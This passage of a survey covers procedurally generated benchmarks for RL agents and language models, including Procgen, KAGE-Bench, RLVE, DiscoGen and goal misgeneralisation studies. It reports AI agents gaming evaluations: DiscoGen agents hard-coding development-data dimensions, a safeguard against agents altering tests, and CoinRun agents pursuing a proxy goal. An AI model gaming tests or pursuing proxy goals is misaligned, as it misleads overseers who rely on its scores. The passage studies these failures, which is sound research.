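An L2 penalty, dropout, data augmentation and batch normalisation each improved performance on new levels, although dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same weakness.

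Adding randomness helped most. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave the policy a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied. Their result is compatible with the maze study. Zhang and colleagues also saw a small benefit from training with random starts, but their main point was that randomness doesn't reliably prevent or reveal memorisation. The ranking of techniques in CoinRun is only rough, because the runs with added randomness lasted 512 million steps and most of the others lasted 256 million.

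### Procgen's 16 games

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted the variety of the Atari collection without its fixed levels. All the games use the same 15 actions and show the agent 64×64-pixel colour images, so a researcher can train the same kind of agent on all of them. The table groups the games loosely by type.

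| Type | Games | Examples of what the seed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Platform games | CoinRun, Jumper, Climber, Ninja | Platforms, obstacles, enemies |
| Mazes and digging | Maze, Heist, Chaser, Miner | Walls, locks and keys, boulders and diamonds |
| Shooting and throwing | StarPilot, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, BossFight | Caves and rooms, enemy types and timing, a boss's health and attacks |
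| Dodging and collecting | FruitBot, Leaper, BigFish | Gaps in walls, lanes of traffic, the timing and position of fish |

The seed also selects the artwork and background. The designers believe more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable, though the generators don't guarantee it.

The standard test of generalisation has two versions. The hard version uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps per game, and the easy version uses 200 levels and 25 million steps. The tester then runs the policy on the full distribution of levels. "Easy" and "hard" describe the distribution as a whole, so individual levels still vary widely within each version.

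To combine the games, researchers rescale each score R as

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is the highest possible score or an estimate of it. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. A blind policy therefore earns half the maximum reward, and an agent that earns 8 gets a rescaled score of 0.6, not 0.8.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The usual training set of 500 levels is therefore deliberately small, near the point where agents start to generalise. In some games the gap was small only because the agents also played their training levels badly.

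Network size again made a large difference. The researchers doubled and quadrupled the width of the IMPALA network, which multiplied the number of weights by about four and sixteen. The wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels. The small Atari network, which had worked adequately on CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on Procgen, and an experimenter who tried only that network might have blamed the learning algorithm.

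In another experiment, the agent trained on a fixed sequence of levels instead of random ones. It moved on only after completing the current level, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games it became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The rising training score had given "an illusion of meaningful progress", in the paper's words.

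Training on a single level can stop an agent from learning. For eight of the games, the designers picked one difficult level on which random play almost never earns a reward. After 200 million steps of training on that level alone, PPO still scored zero in all eight. An agent trained on many levels can learn the necessary skills on easier ones, which supports the curriculum explanation from CoinRun-Platforms.

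### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The CoinRun and Procgen results above are from 2018 and 2019, so they describe the agents of that time. More recent scores are not fully comparable, even on the same benchmark, because researchers use different games, training budgets and test levels.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result on the easy version, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. Its agent learns the values of actions with several networks at once and resets layers whose weights become badly unbalanced. On new levels, the agent's mean rescaled score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the original PPO agent. The gap in interquartile mean was larger, at 0.39 compared with 0.27.

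This is a clear improvement on PPO, an older baseline, but the comparison included no other methods, so it doesn't show which recent method is best. The gains were largest in games such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards come often. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. Chen and colleagues point out that their method makes value estimates more stable but doesn't help an agent explore or plan a long route.

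An average over games can also hide where the gap comes from. In Keshari's 2026 runs of 25 million steps, PPO scored as follows on the rescaled measure:

| Game | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| FruitBot | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Heist | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Heist accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gap. Training on 200 levels was almost enough for the agent to generalise in StarPilot, where it mainly has to dodge and shoot, but produced no measurable improvement on new levels in Heist, where it must find keys and open locks in an unfamiliar maze. The average of 0.33 matches the original PPO score reported by Chen and colleagues, but the two numbers are not comparable because the average covers only three games.

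Some researchers use Procgen without testing generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 200 fixed levels and evaluates on the same 200. Its best variant scored 24% above the baseline. This is a training score, which is relevant to the paper's question of how agents learn in parallel environments. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains on 200 levels, all easy, but tests on the full distribution. The description "Procgen with 200 levels" fits both papers, so readers have to check which levels produced the score.

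### Tracing a failure to one visual change

Procgen measures how well an agent generalises overall, but a poor score is hard to explain because each new seed changes several features of a level at once. If an agent completes level 12 of a game and fails level 8,000, for example, the failed level may have a different background, a different enemy and a longer route, and the tester can't tell which of these caused the failure.

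*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) is designed to isolate the effect of visual changes on an agent's performance. It uses a single platform game with 93 settings, from which it builds 34 pairs of versions. The two versions in a pair differ in one visual setting and have the same physics and rewards. The agent trains on one version and is tested on both. The pairs fall into six groups, with changes ranging from a new background to a different colour for the player's character.

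The argument for this design can be stated exactly. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image that the agent sees and ξ the visual settings. The game draws image o in state s with probability O_ξ(o | s), and the policy responds with action a with probability π(a | o). Averaging over the possible images gives the agent's behaviour in terms of the true state:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s).

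For example, suppose the player stands at the edge of a gap and the game shows this state brightly lit half the time and dark the other half. If the policy jumps with probability 0.3 when the image is bright and 0.9 when it is dark, it jumps with probability 0.6 overall. Changing how often the image is dark changes the overall probability, although the gap and the rules of jumping remain the same.

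Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the image-based policy π under settings ξ gives the same expected return as running π_ξ in the underlying game. If the return falls when only ξ changes, the cause must be the policy's response to the new images. The proof assumes a policy without memory. The comparison also identifies only which setting caused the drop, not which feature of the image did. For instance, a new background also changes how clearly the character stands out.

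For each pair, the researchers trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps. The table gives average success rates and the loss as a percentage of the original rate.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training version | Success, changed version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
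| Colour of the layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

Individual pairs are often more informative than the group averages. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8% on the same colours. The physics and the test were the same, so a little variety in training accounted for most of the difference. Procgen can show that training on more levels helps, but it can't show that training on three background colours greatly reduces a particular failure.

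Adding distracting characters with 27 different appearances had no effect on success, but adding seven shapes that looked exactly like the player's character cut success by 92%, presumably because the policy could no longer distinguish the shape it controlled from the others.

Success rates in this game can be misleading, however. An agent succeeds only if it covers at least 490 units of distance, and a perfect run covers about 500. With image filters, the average distance fell by only 11.7% while the success rate fell almost to zero, so many agents could still move forward but failed to finish. A policy that always holds down "right" and "jump" succeeded 59% of the time, far more often than the trained agents did with changed filters or lighting. Its total reward was very low, though, because the game penalises jumping.

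Two choices in the experiment affect the results. Cherepanov and colleagues recorded each agent's best score at any point in training, separately for the two versions of the game. A user who couldn't test on the changed version would not know when to stop training, so scores in practice would probably be lower. They also selected the 34 pairs after a trial with PPO, looking for a mixture of small and large failures. The groups' ranking therefore partly reflects which pairs they chose, and they warn against treating it as universal.

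They also tried established methods for making image-based agents more robust. Covering random patches of the image with colour, much as in the CoinRun experiment, improved PPO on seven of the eight hardest pairs but left large gaps. Three other methods (CURL, DrQ and SVEA) and a version of PPO with randomly cropped images failed to learn the game. The researchers think that cropping and shifting the image, which are meant to make a policy ignore irrelevant changes, also hid the exact positions an agent needs to time its jumps.

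### Six thousand simulated buildings

Procgen and KAGE-Bench are games, so good scores on them may not carry over to practical control. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies procedural generation to heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its generator produces models for EnergyPlus, an established simulator of energy use in buildings. The benchmark contains 1,000 each of houses, restaurants, warehouses, retail stores, small offices and medium offices. The agent has two controls in a house and 36 in a medium office.

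The generator bases its houses on Québec housing statistics. For commercial buildings, it varies size, window area, insulation and air leakage within limits based on North American building standards. These limits depend on the climate, so buildings in colder places tend to be better sealed and insulated. This avoids the problem with the cart-and-pole generator, whose independent draws can combine values that rarely occur together.

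The reward at each step penalises uncomfortable temperatures and, if the tester wishes, energy use:

r = −(average of (T − T_target)² over the rooms or zones) − w · E / E_base,

where E is the energy used per square metre and E_base is the average amount that a conventional controller uses in that type of building and climate. If two zones are 1 °C and 2 °C away from their targets, the first term is −2.5. If energy use equals the conventional average and w = 0.5, the total is −3.0. Dividing by E_base keeps the energy term on a similar scale in every building, but the same w can still lead to different behaviour. With a high w, agents in small offices simply turned the system off, while the temperatures in medium offices hardly changed.

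The tester can vary four things separately:

| What changes between training and test | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal | A new target temperature, or a new penalty for energy use |
| The dynamics | The same type of building with a different climate, size or insulation |
| The controls | Training with airflow only, then adding control of the air temperature |
| The type of building | Training on retail stores and testing on warehouses |

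Most benchmarks in this report keep the same list of actions throughout. Adding controls is a different kind of test, because an ordinary network has a fixed number of outputs and can't run in a building that needs more.

Taboga and colleagues used 100 test houses to study changing dynamics. They trained a specialist policy on each house and compared the specialists with a general policy, which moved to a new training house after every episode. A second general policy was also given facts about the house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The specialists did best by a substantial margin. The policy given the facts came second, so providing the parameters helped, unlike with the two-legged walker described earlier. Both general policies usually kept the temperature near its target but failed badly in a few houses.

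The general policies may have trained on too few houses. Each policy trained for four million steps, and an episode takes 25,920 steps (90 winter days in five-minute steps). A general policy therefore trained for only about 150 episodes, with a different house in most of them, while each specialist trained only in the house where it was tested. If houses resemble game levels in this respect, several thousand training houses could narrow the gap, but the experiment doesn't test this.

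An agent can also score poorly in a new building because the control problem is hard, rather than because the agent generalises poorly. Taboga and colleagues divide each agent's total penalty by that of the conventional controller, so a score below 1 means the agent did better. Specialist PPO policies for houses with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty had a median score of 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. In retail stores with a constant target, specialist policies beat the conventional controller in none of the eight test buildings in either season, even though they had trained in those buildings. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had tuned the conventional controllers on the test buildings.

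In a final experiment, one policy learned to control retail stores, restaurants and both types of office. It processes each zone and piece of equipment as a separate element, so it can handle any number of them. After a million training steps, it adapted to 20 new buildings and beat the conventional controller in some of them. The new buildings appear to be of the same four types used in training, so the test shows that one policy can control several types but not that it can control a type it wasn't trained on.

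### What can testers control in other benchmarks?

Other generators offer different compromises between variety and control. Samvelyan's toolkit, MiniHack, gives the tester detailed control over small game levels. XLand-MiniGrid varies the rules of a grid world as well as its layout, so an agent may have to experiment to learn what happens when it puts two objects together. Craftax is a large survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. Kinetix generates two-dimensional physics problems from simple parts.

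| Benchmark | What the tester mainly controls | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Game, difficulty version and set of seeds | Rules of each game |
| MiniHack | Maps, objects, monsters and how much to randomise | Basic rules of NetHack |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Room layout, goals and rules for combining objects | Grid world and basic actions |
| Craftax | Mainly the seed that generates the world | Rules and list of achievements |
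| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors and thrusters | Laws of motion and the kind of goal |
| KAGE-Bench | One visual setting at a time | Physics and rewards |
| Building2Building | Goal, dynamics, controls or type of building | Basic physics of heat and air |

Craftax suits a tester who wants long, varied episodes but doesn't need to trace a failure to one property. MiniHack is better for testing a particular suspected weakness, such as an inability to use a key. XLand-MiniGrid is the most natural choice for testing online adaptation, because an agent that can't see the rules in advance has to learn them during the test. Kinetix can vary the structure of a physical task, whereas the generators in the previous section varied only numbers such as mass and friction.

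### What has fast simulation made cheaper?

Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. Even so, training an agent with PPO on one game for 200 million steps took about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-hours. One run of each of the 16 games took about 384 GPU-hours, and five runs of each would take 1,920. The easy version needs about 3 GPU-hours per game, or 48 for all 16, which helps explain why researchers with small budgets use it.

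Several newer benchmarks, including XLand-MiniGrid, Craftax and KAGE-Bench, run the simulation on the GPU. This lets them advance thousands of copies of the game at once without moving data back and forth between the CPU and GPU. KAGE-Bench reaches up to 33 million steps per second on one GPU with 65,536 copies running in parallel. At that speed, simulating the 25 million steps of a training run would take less than a second.

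Training is much slower than simulation alone because the agent also has to process the images and update its network. Cherepanov and colleagues report about 52,000 training steps per second, less than 0.2% of the simulator's top speed, so a faster simulator would save almost no time. At the reported training speed, a run should take about eight minutes, but they give 1.5 hours, including saving checkpoints and videos. They don't explain the difference, though repeated tests during training may account for some of it.

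All 340 runs together took about 500 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 GPU-hours per run of 25 million steps. This is only half the time needed for an easy Procgen game, even though the simulator is thousands of times faster than a game running on one processor core. The comparison is rough because the hardware, networks and image sizes differ. The reduction in time should be larger for agents that receive a short list of numbers instead of an image, because their networks have much less to compute.

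Simulators can also be fast without a graphics processor. One EnergyPlus step in Building2Building takes about 0.02 milliseconds for a house and 0.41 milliseconds for a medium office, so simulating four million steps takes less than a minute and a half for the house and about 27 minutes for the office.

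## How are generators used with language models?

Text problems take even less computation to generate than fast simulations, because a program only has to fill in a template. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have therefore returned to generators, which they now use mainly to produce training problems. A program can produce endless problems in arithmetic or logic, make them harder on request and check the answers without human help.

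In this kind of training, the language model is the policy, the problem is the observation, and the model's whole written answer usually counts as one action. A checking program gives the reward. Collecting problems with known answers, the alternative to generating them, is expensive. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that one set of about 103,000 mathematics problems cost roughly $138,000 and took roughly 127,000 GPU-hours to build.

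Unlike a cart-and-pole agent, which starts untrained, a language model has already learned from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. If its score rises during training, it may have learned a new skill or only become better at using an old one. The generator's parameters usually change the text of a problem, such as the length of a list to sort, instead of physical dynamics such as friction. The prompt normally contains all the information required to solve the problem, so two identical prompts rarely call for different answers, and a single policy can be optimal for every instance.

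### Inside a text generator

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators, each with its own checker. The tasks include algebra, graph problems, logic and games. Difficulty parameters set a problem's complexity, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Structural parameters change its basic form, such as the number of dimensions. Stylistic parameters change only its presentation, such as variable names.

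One of the simplest generators, spell_backward, produces tasks in which the model must write a word backwards, and its difficulty parameter is the length of the word. With the length set to five, an instance might be "maple", for which the correct answer is "elpam". The checker reverses the word and compares the result with the model's answer. In the training experiments, models received a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for correct formatting. Rewards rose sharply at the start of training, partly because the models quickly learned the format.

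Stojanovski and colleagues tested existing models on an easy and a hard setting of each generator. The table shows how many percentage points lower two reasoning models from early 2025 scored on the hard setting than on the easy one.

| Type of problem | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

They suggest that the models may have learned to apply solution templates and lack robust strategies. But a sound method can also produce a steep fall if each step carries a small risk of error. A model that gets each letter right 98% of the time when it reverses a word will reverse 90% of five-letter words correctly, but only 55% of thirty-letter words. A tester who varies the length in small steps can compare the model's scores with this curve. If the scores fall faster than the curve, the method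 itself is probably breaking down on long words.

### Keeping the problems hard enough

Difficulty matters in training because the usual algorithms learn by comparing several answers to the same problem. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare. Suppose the model writes eight independent answers and each is correct with probability p. The chance that the problem is useful for training is

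1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p = 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The model therefore learns less from a fixed set of problems as it improves.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on spell_backward, starting with three-letter words and increasing the length whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. This model learned faster than one trained on all lengths from the start, and it ended up better, even on the longest words.

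RLVE applies a similar rule to 400 generators at once. Each consists of an input template, a program that draws the parameters and a checker. The checker doesn't need to solve the problem. For a Sudoku puzzle, the generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, and the checker tests whether the answer obeys the rules, so it accepts any valid solution.

Every generator has a difficulty level d that starts at 0. The training program draws problems evenly from a range of levels and tracks the model's accuracy at the highest one. Once the model has made enough attempts at that level with at least 90% accuracy, the program adds a harder level. It also limits the number of levels in the range, so the easiest ones eventually drop out. For example, with a limit of four levels and a highest level of 6, the model practises on levels 3 to 6.

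Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. When the fixed range contained only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered both and stopped learning. When it ran from 0 to 100, the model kept learning but did worse, because most problems were unsuitable. A well-chosen fixed range might solve this for one generator, but not for hundreds. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 generators, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across generators. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but still gave worse results than the adaptive rule.

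### Does practice on some generators help with others?

Training on some generators often improves performance on others, though the size of the benefit varies greatly. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters (here meaning the weights of its network) on one category of problems and tested it on others. Some of the results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before (%) | After (%) |
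|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC (abstract visual puzzles) | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The largest gains may not come entirely from better reasoning. The scores exclude the reward for formatting, but the checker would presumably have marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find it in the expected place. If so, a model that learned only to format its answers correctly could improve in every category. Training a second model on the format alone would show how much formatting contributes to the gains.

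Gains within a category were smaller. The researchers trained on several tasks and tested on 50 problems from a different task of the same type. Algebra improved by 11.7 points, arithmetic by 6.3 from 89.7%, and cognition by 2.0. In games the score rose from zero to 3.3%, which Stojanovski and colleagues interpret as a sign that training can create new abilities. However, 3.3% of 50 problems is fewer than two correct answers.

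Performance on outside benchmarks also improved unevenly. After training on the library's mathematical generators, two small models each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard error of each score was more than one point, so these gains are not evidence of improvement. On the harder MATH benchmark, one model gained 1.1 points and the other 9.7, and only the second gain is clearly larger than the noise.

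RLVE provides better evidence that the number of generators matters. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 generators for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models scored better on the test generators when they were trained on more generators. Even one generator could supply unlimited problems, so the benefit came from training on different kinds of problem, not from extra data. The result is similar to Procgen's, where agents needed many levels to generalise to new levels of the same game, but here the models generalised to new kinds of task.

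In their final experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 generators and tested on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems. RLVE raised its average score by 3.37 points with about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing the original training added 0.49 points with 3,600. This is a weak comparison, because the model had already stopped improving on the original problems. In a fairer one, they trained two copies of another small model in the same way but on different problems. The copy trained with RLVE scored about two points higher than the one trained on the expensive mathematics set.

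### Generating research problems

The problems described so far each have a correct answer. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a generator of open-ended problems in which an AI agent must invent part of a machine-learning algorithm. Whiteson, the first author of the 2009 proposal, is among the paper's senior authors. DiscoGen specifies each task with seven settings. The table gives one of the paper's examples.

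| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Research area | Reinforcement learning |
| Parts the agent must write | The loss function and the network |
| Problems for development | Ant and Freeway |
| Hidden problems for the test | Pusher and Craftax |
| Software variant | A network with memory |
| Goal | The highest score, as opposed to speed or low energy use |
| Starting code | Empty functions, as opposed to a working standard version |

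The agent writes code, runs it on Ant and Freeway, and revises it. When the agent finishes, DiscoGen creates the code for the hidden problems and uses the agent's algorithm to train a new model on each one. The test measures whether the algorithm works on problems the agent didn't use to develop it. DiscoGen also restores any files the agent wasn't supposed to change, so the agent can't raise its score by altering the test.

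DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but this number says little about their variety. With m replaceable parts, d datasets and b software variants, most research areas have

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

tasks. The 2 and the 3 stand for the choices of starting code and goal. The last bracket counts the ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one dataset in each of the first two groups. Predicting greenhouse gases has only two parts, four datasets and one software variant, yet this gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks. One of the 14 research areas, reinforcement learning with several agents, accounts for 98% of the total. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the area first and then a task within it.

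Three open language models attempted DiscoBench, a fixed selection of DiscoGen tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a working solution in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part of the algorithm, but in 40.5% when it had to write every part. Some failures were syntax errors. Others were due to environment overfitting, where the agent hard-coded the dimensions of the development data and its code didn't work on the hidden problems.

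Goldie and colleagues also compared the solutions using the Elo rating system from chess, which converts wins and losses into points. On the hidden problems, the standard human-written algorithms were rated 1,144 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was rated 998. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 146 points means the lower-rated side wins about 30% of the time. The three models tested didn't reliably match well-known algorithms, though stronger models might do better.

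In another experiment, a second language model revised the agent's instructions 30 times, based on the agent's results. Across the 30 revisions, the experiment used 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The table shows the agent's ratings with the final instructions.

| Different tasks used | Familiar areas, development problems | Familiar areas, hidden problems | New areas, hidden problems |
|---|---|---|---|
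| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

The rating on hidden problems rose with every increase in variety. The improvement from 1 to 30 tasks is clear in familiar research areas, but the confidence intervals overlap in new areas. Ratings on the development problems did not show this pattern, so a researcher who looked only at those ratings would have missed the benefit of variety.

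### Consistency on easy questions

A benchmark can measure robustness to variation without a generator or an interactive environment. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

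Like a generator's parameters, the variations change the surface of a task while the required skill stays the same. Each answer is a one-step episode, and the model doesn't learn between questions, so this is a form of zero-shot test. But people fixed the questions in advance, and no program can draw more from a stated distribution. Kelly and colleagues left out tasks with several steps so that the results would depend on the model and not on the software around it.

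If a model answers the four questions correctly with probabilities q₁ to q₄, its expected score on a single try is their average, while its chance of getting credit for the family is (q₁q₂q₃q₄)⁴. The strict score is therefore much more sensitive to a weakness on one question. A model that always answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right half the time averages 87.5% but earns credit for the family only 6% of the time.

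Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real scores are much higher, so these models must answer most families without error and fail repeatedly on a few. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models.

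The scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8%, but this was on a single attempt, so it isn't comparable with the strict scores.

A model can fail the strict measure because it answers the same question differently each time or because a small change to the question makes it answer wrongly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures these separately, as sampling stability and perturbation stability. The distinction is similar to that between running an agent with many random seeds and testing it in many environments. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) focuses on wording, rewriting each question from existing benchmarks in at least five ways. It classes a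 question as reliable if the model answers every version correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how many questions they answer reliably.

### Does a public generator prevent contamination?

Contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, is a serious problem for fixed public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination and flawed tests as reasons for abandoning a widely used set of programming tasks.

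A generator makes it much harder to succeed by remembering answers, because the tester can draw new problems after training ends. But problems can still repeat at the easiest settings. There are only 17,576 possible three-letter strings, and far fewer three-letter words, so a long training run on spell_backward with words of this length would repeat many of them. Stojanovski and colleagues say that their library eliminates concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical, which can't be true of these settings.

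The larger problem is that anyone can train on the generator itself. Reasoning Gym and RLVE are designed for such training. A model that has practised on millions of their problems may know each task's exact phrasing, expected format and best method, even if every test problem is new. Keeping the test seeds secret doesn't prevent this, so the tester may have to hide more than the seeds.

| What the tester keeps secret | What this rules out | What could still raise the score |
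|---|---|---|
| The test seeds | Remembering most of the answers | Practice on the same template and difficulty |
| The parameter ranges as well | Deliberate practice at exactly the tested difficulty | Practice on other versions of the same task |
| The whole generator | Practice on this generator | Practice on similar public ones |

Training on a list-sorting generator is overfitting if the score is meant to represent reasoning in general, though not if the target is sorting lists. The open protocol can't prevent this kind of overfitting. The 50 test generators in RLVE were a fair test while Zeng and colleagues kept them out of training. Once they had trained on all 400 generators, they needed outside benchmarks to measure general improvement, and so will anyone else who trains on the full set.

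Another weakness of DiscoGen is that many of its datasets are public, as are good algorithms for them. An agent may recall a published solution even without knowing which dataset the test will use. Goldie and colleagues therefore rate DiscoGen as only partly protected against contamination. They tested their agents before publishing DiscoBench and plan a private version with undisclosed datasets.

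Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This prevents developers from downloading most of the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking those questions for mistakes. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the private questions there, so secrecy depends partly on the developer not training on them. Google DeepMind is running a public competition to find new questions that models get wrong. These could replace old questions that leak or become too easy.

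## What do generators miss, and when are fixed suites better?

Keeping test instances secret stops designers from preparing for each one, but the instances still come from a generator, and every generator keeps many properties of its world constant. An agent can come to depend on one of those constants, and new instances that share it won't reveal the dependence. The best-known example is the coin in CoinRun, which is always at the far right of the level.

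### The coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, many more levels than the larger network had needed to generalise well in the original CoinRun experiments. For the test, they changed only the coin's position, placing it at random somewhere the player could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

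This is an example of goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it still acts competently in new conditions but earns little reward, because its behaviour suits a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour, without any claim about what the agent has in mind. Falling into a pit would instead be a failure of capability. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

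The agents could also have been heading for the wall beside the coin's usual position. To check this, Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall with one that the player could walk through. The agent continued to the right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. PPO also trains a critic network to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not change them significantly. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the policy had learned to move right.

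A success rate alone can hide this fault, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same amount of training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The trained agent may have gained those points just by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found similar faults in three maze tasks:

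| Reward in training | What training left ambiguous | Change in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese | The cheese was always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent went to the corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | The target was both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | The agent chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys | Chests outnumbered keys two to one, so every key was useful | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

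Varying the right property even a little can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, CoinRun agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in a test level. The cheese maze needed more variety, as agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

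### Why new levels from the same generator miss the fault

These agents would have done well on the ordinary Procgen test, which draws its training and test levels from the same distribution. The coin would have been on the right in every test level, so the generalisation gap would have been close to zero.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the argument precise. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as going right. A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

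J(best policy) − J(proxy policy) ≤ α.

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at one that pursues the proxy. The theorem proves only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on what the network learns most easily.

The same inequality limits what a test can reveal. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, a test on 1,000 new levels has a 63% chance of including at least one. But the proxy policy's expected score is at most 0.001 below the best, a difference too small to detect amid the noise. A tester who reads only the average would therefore miss the pattern, though they might notice it by watching every failed episode. If α is zero, testing on more new levels does not help.

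Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied α in three maze tasks. With ordinary random sampling, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the tasks until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

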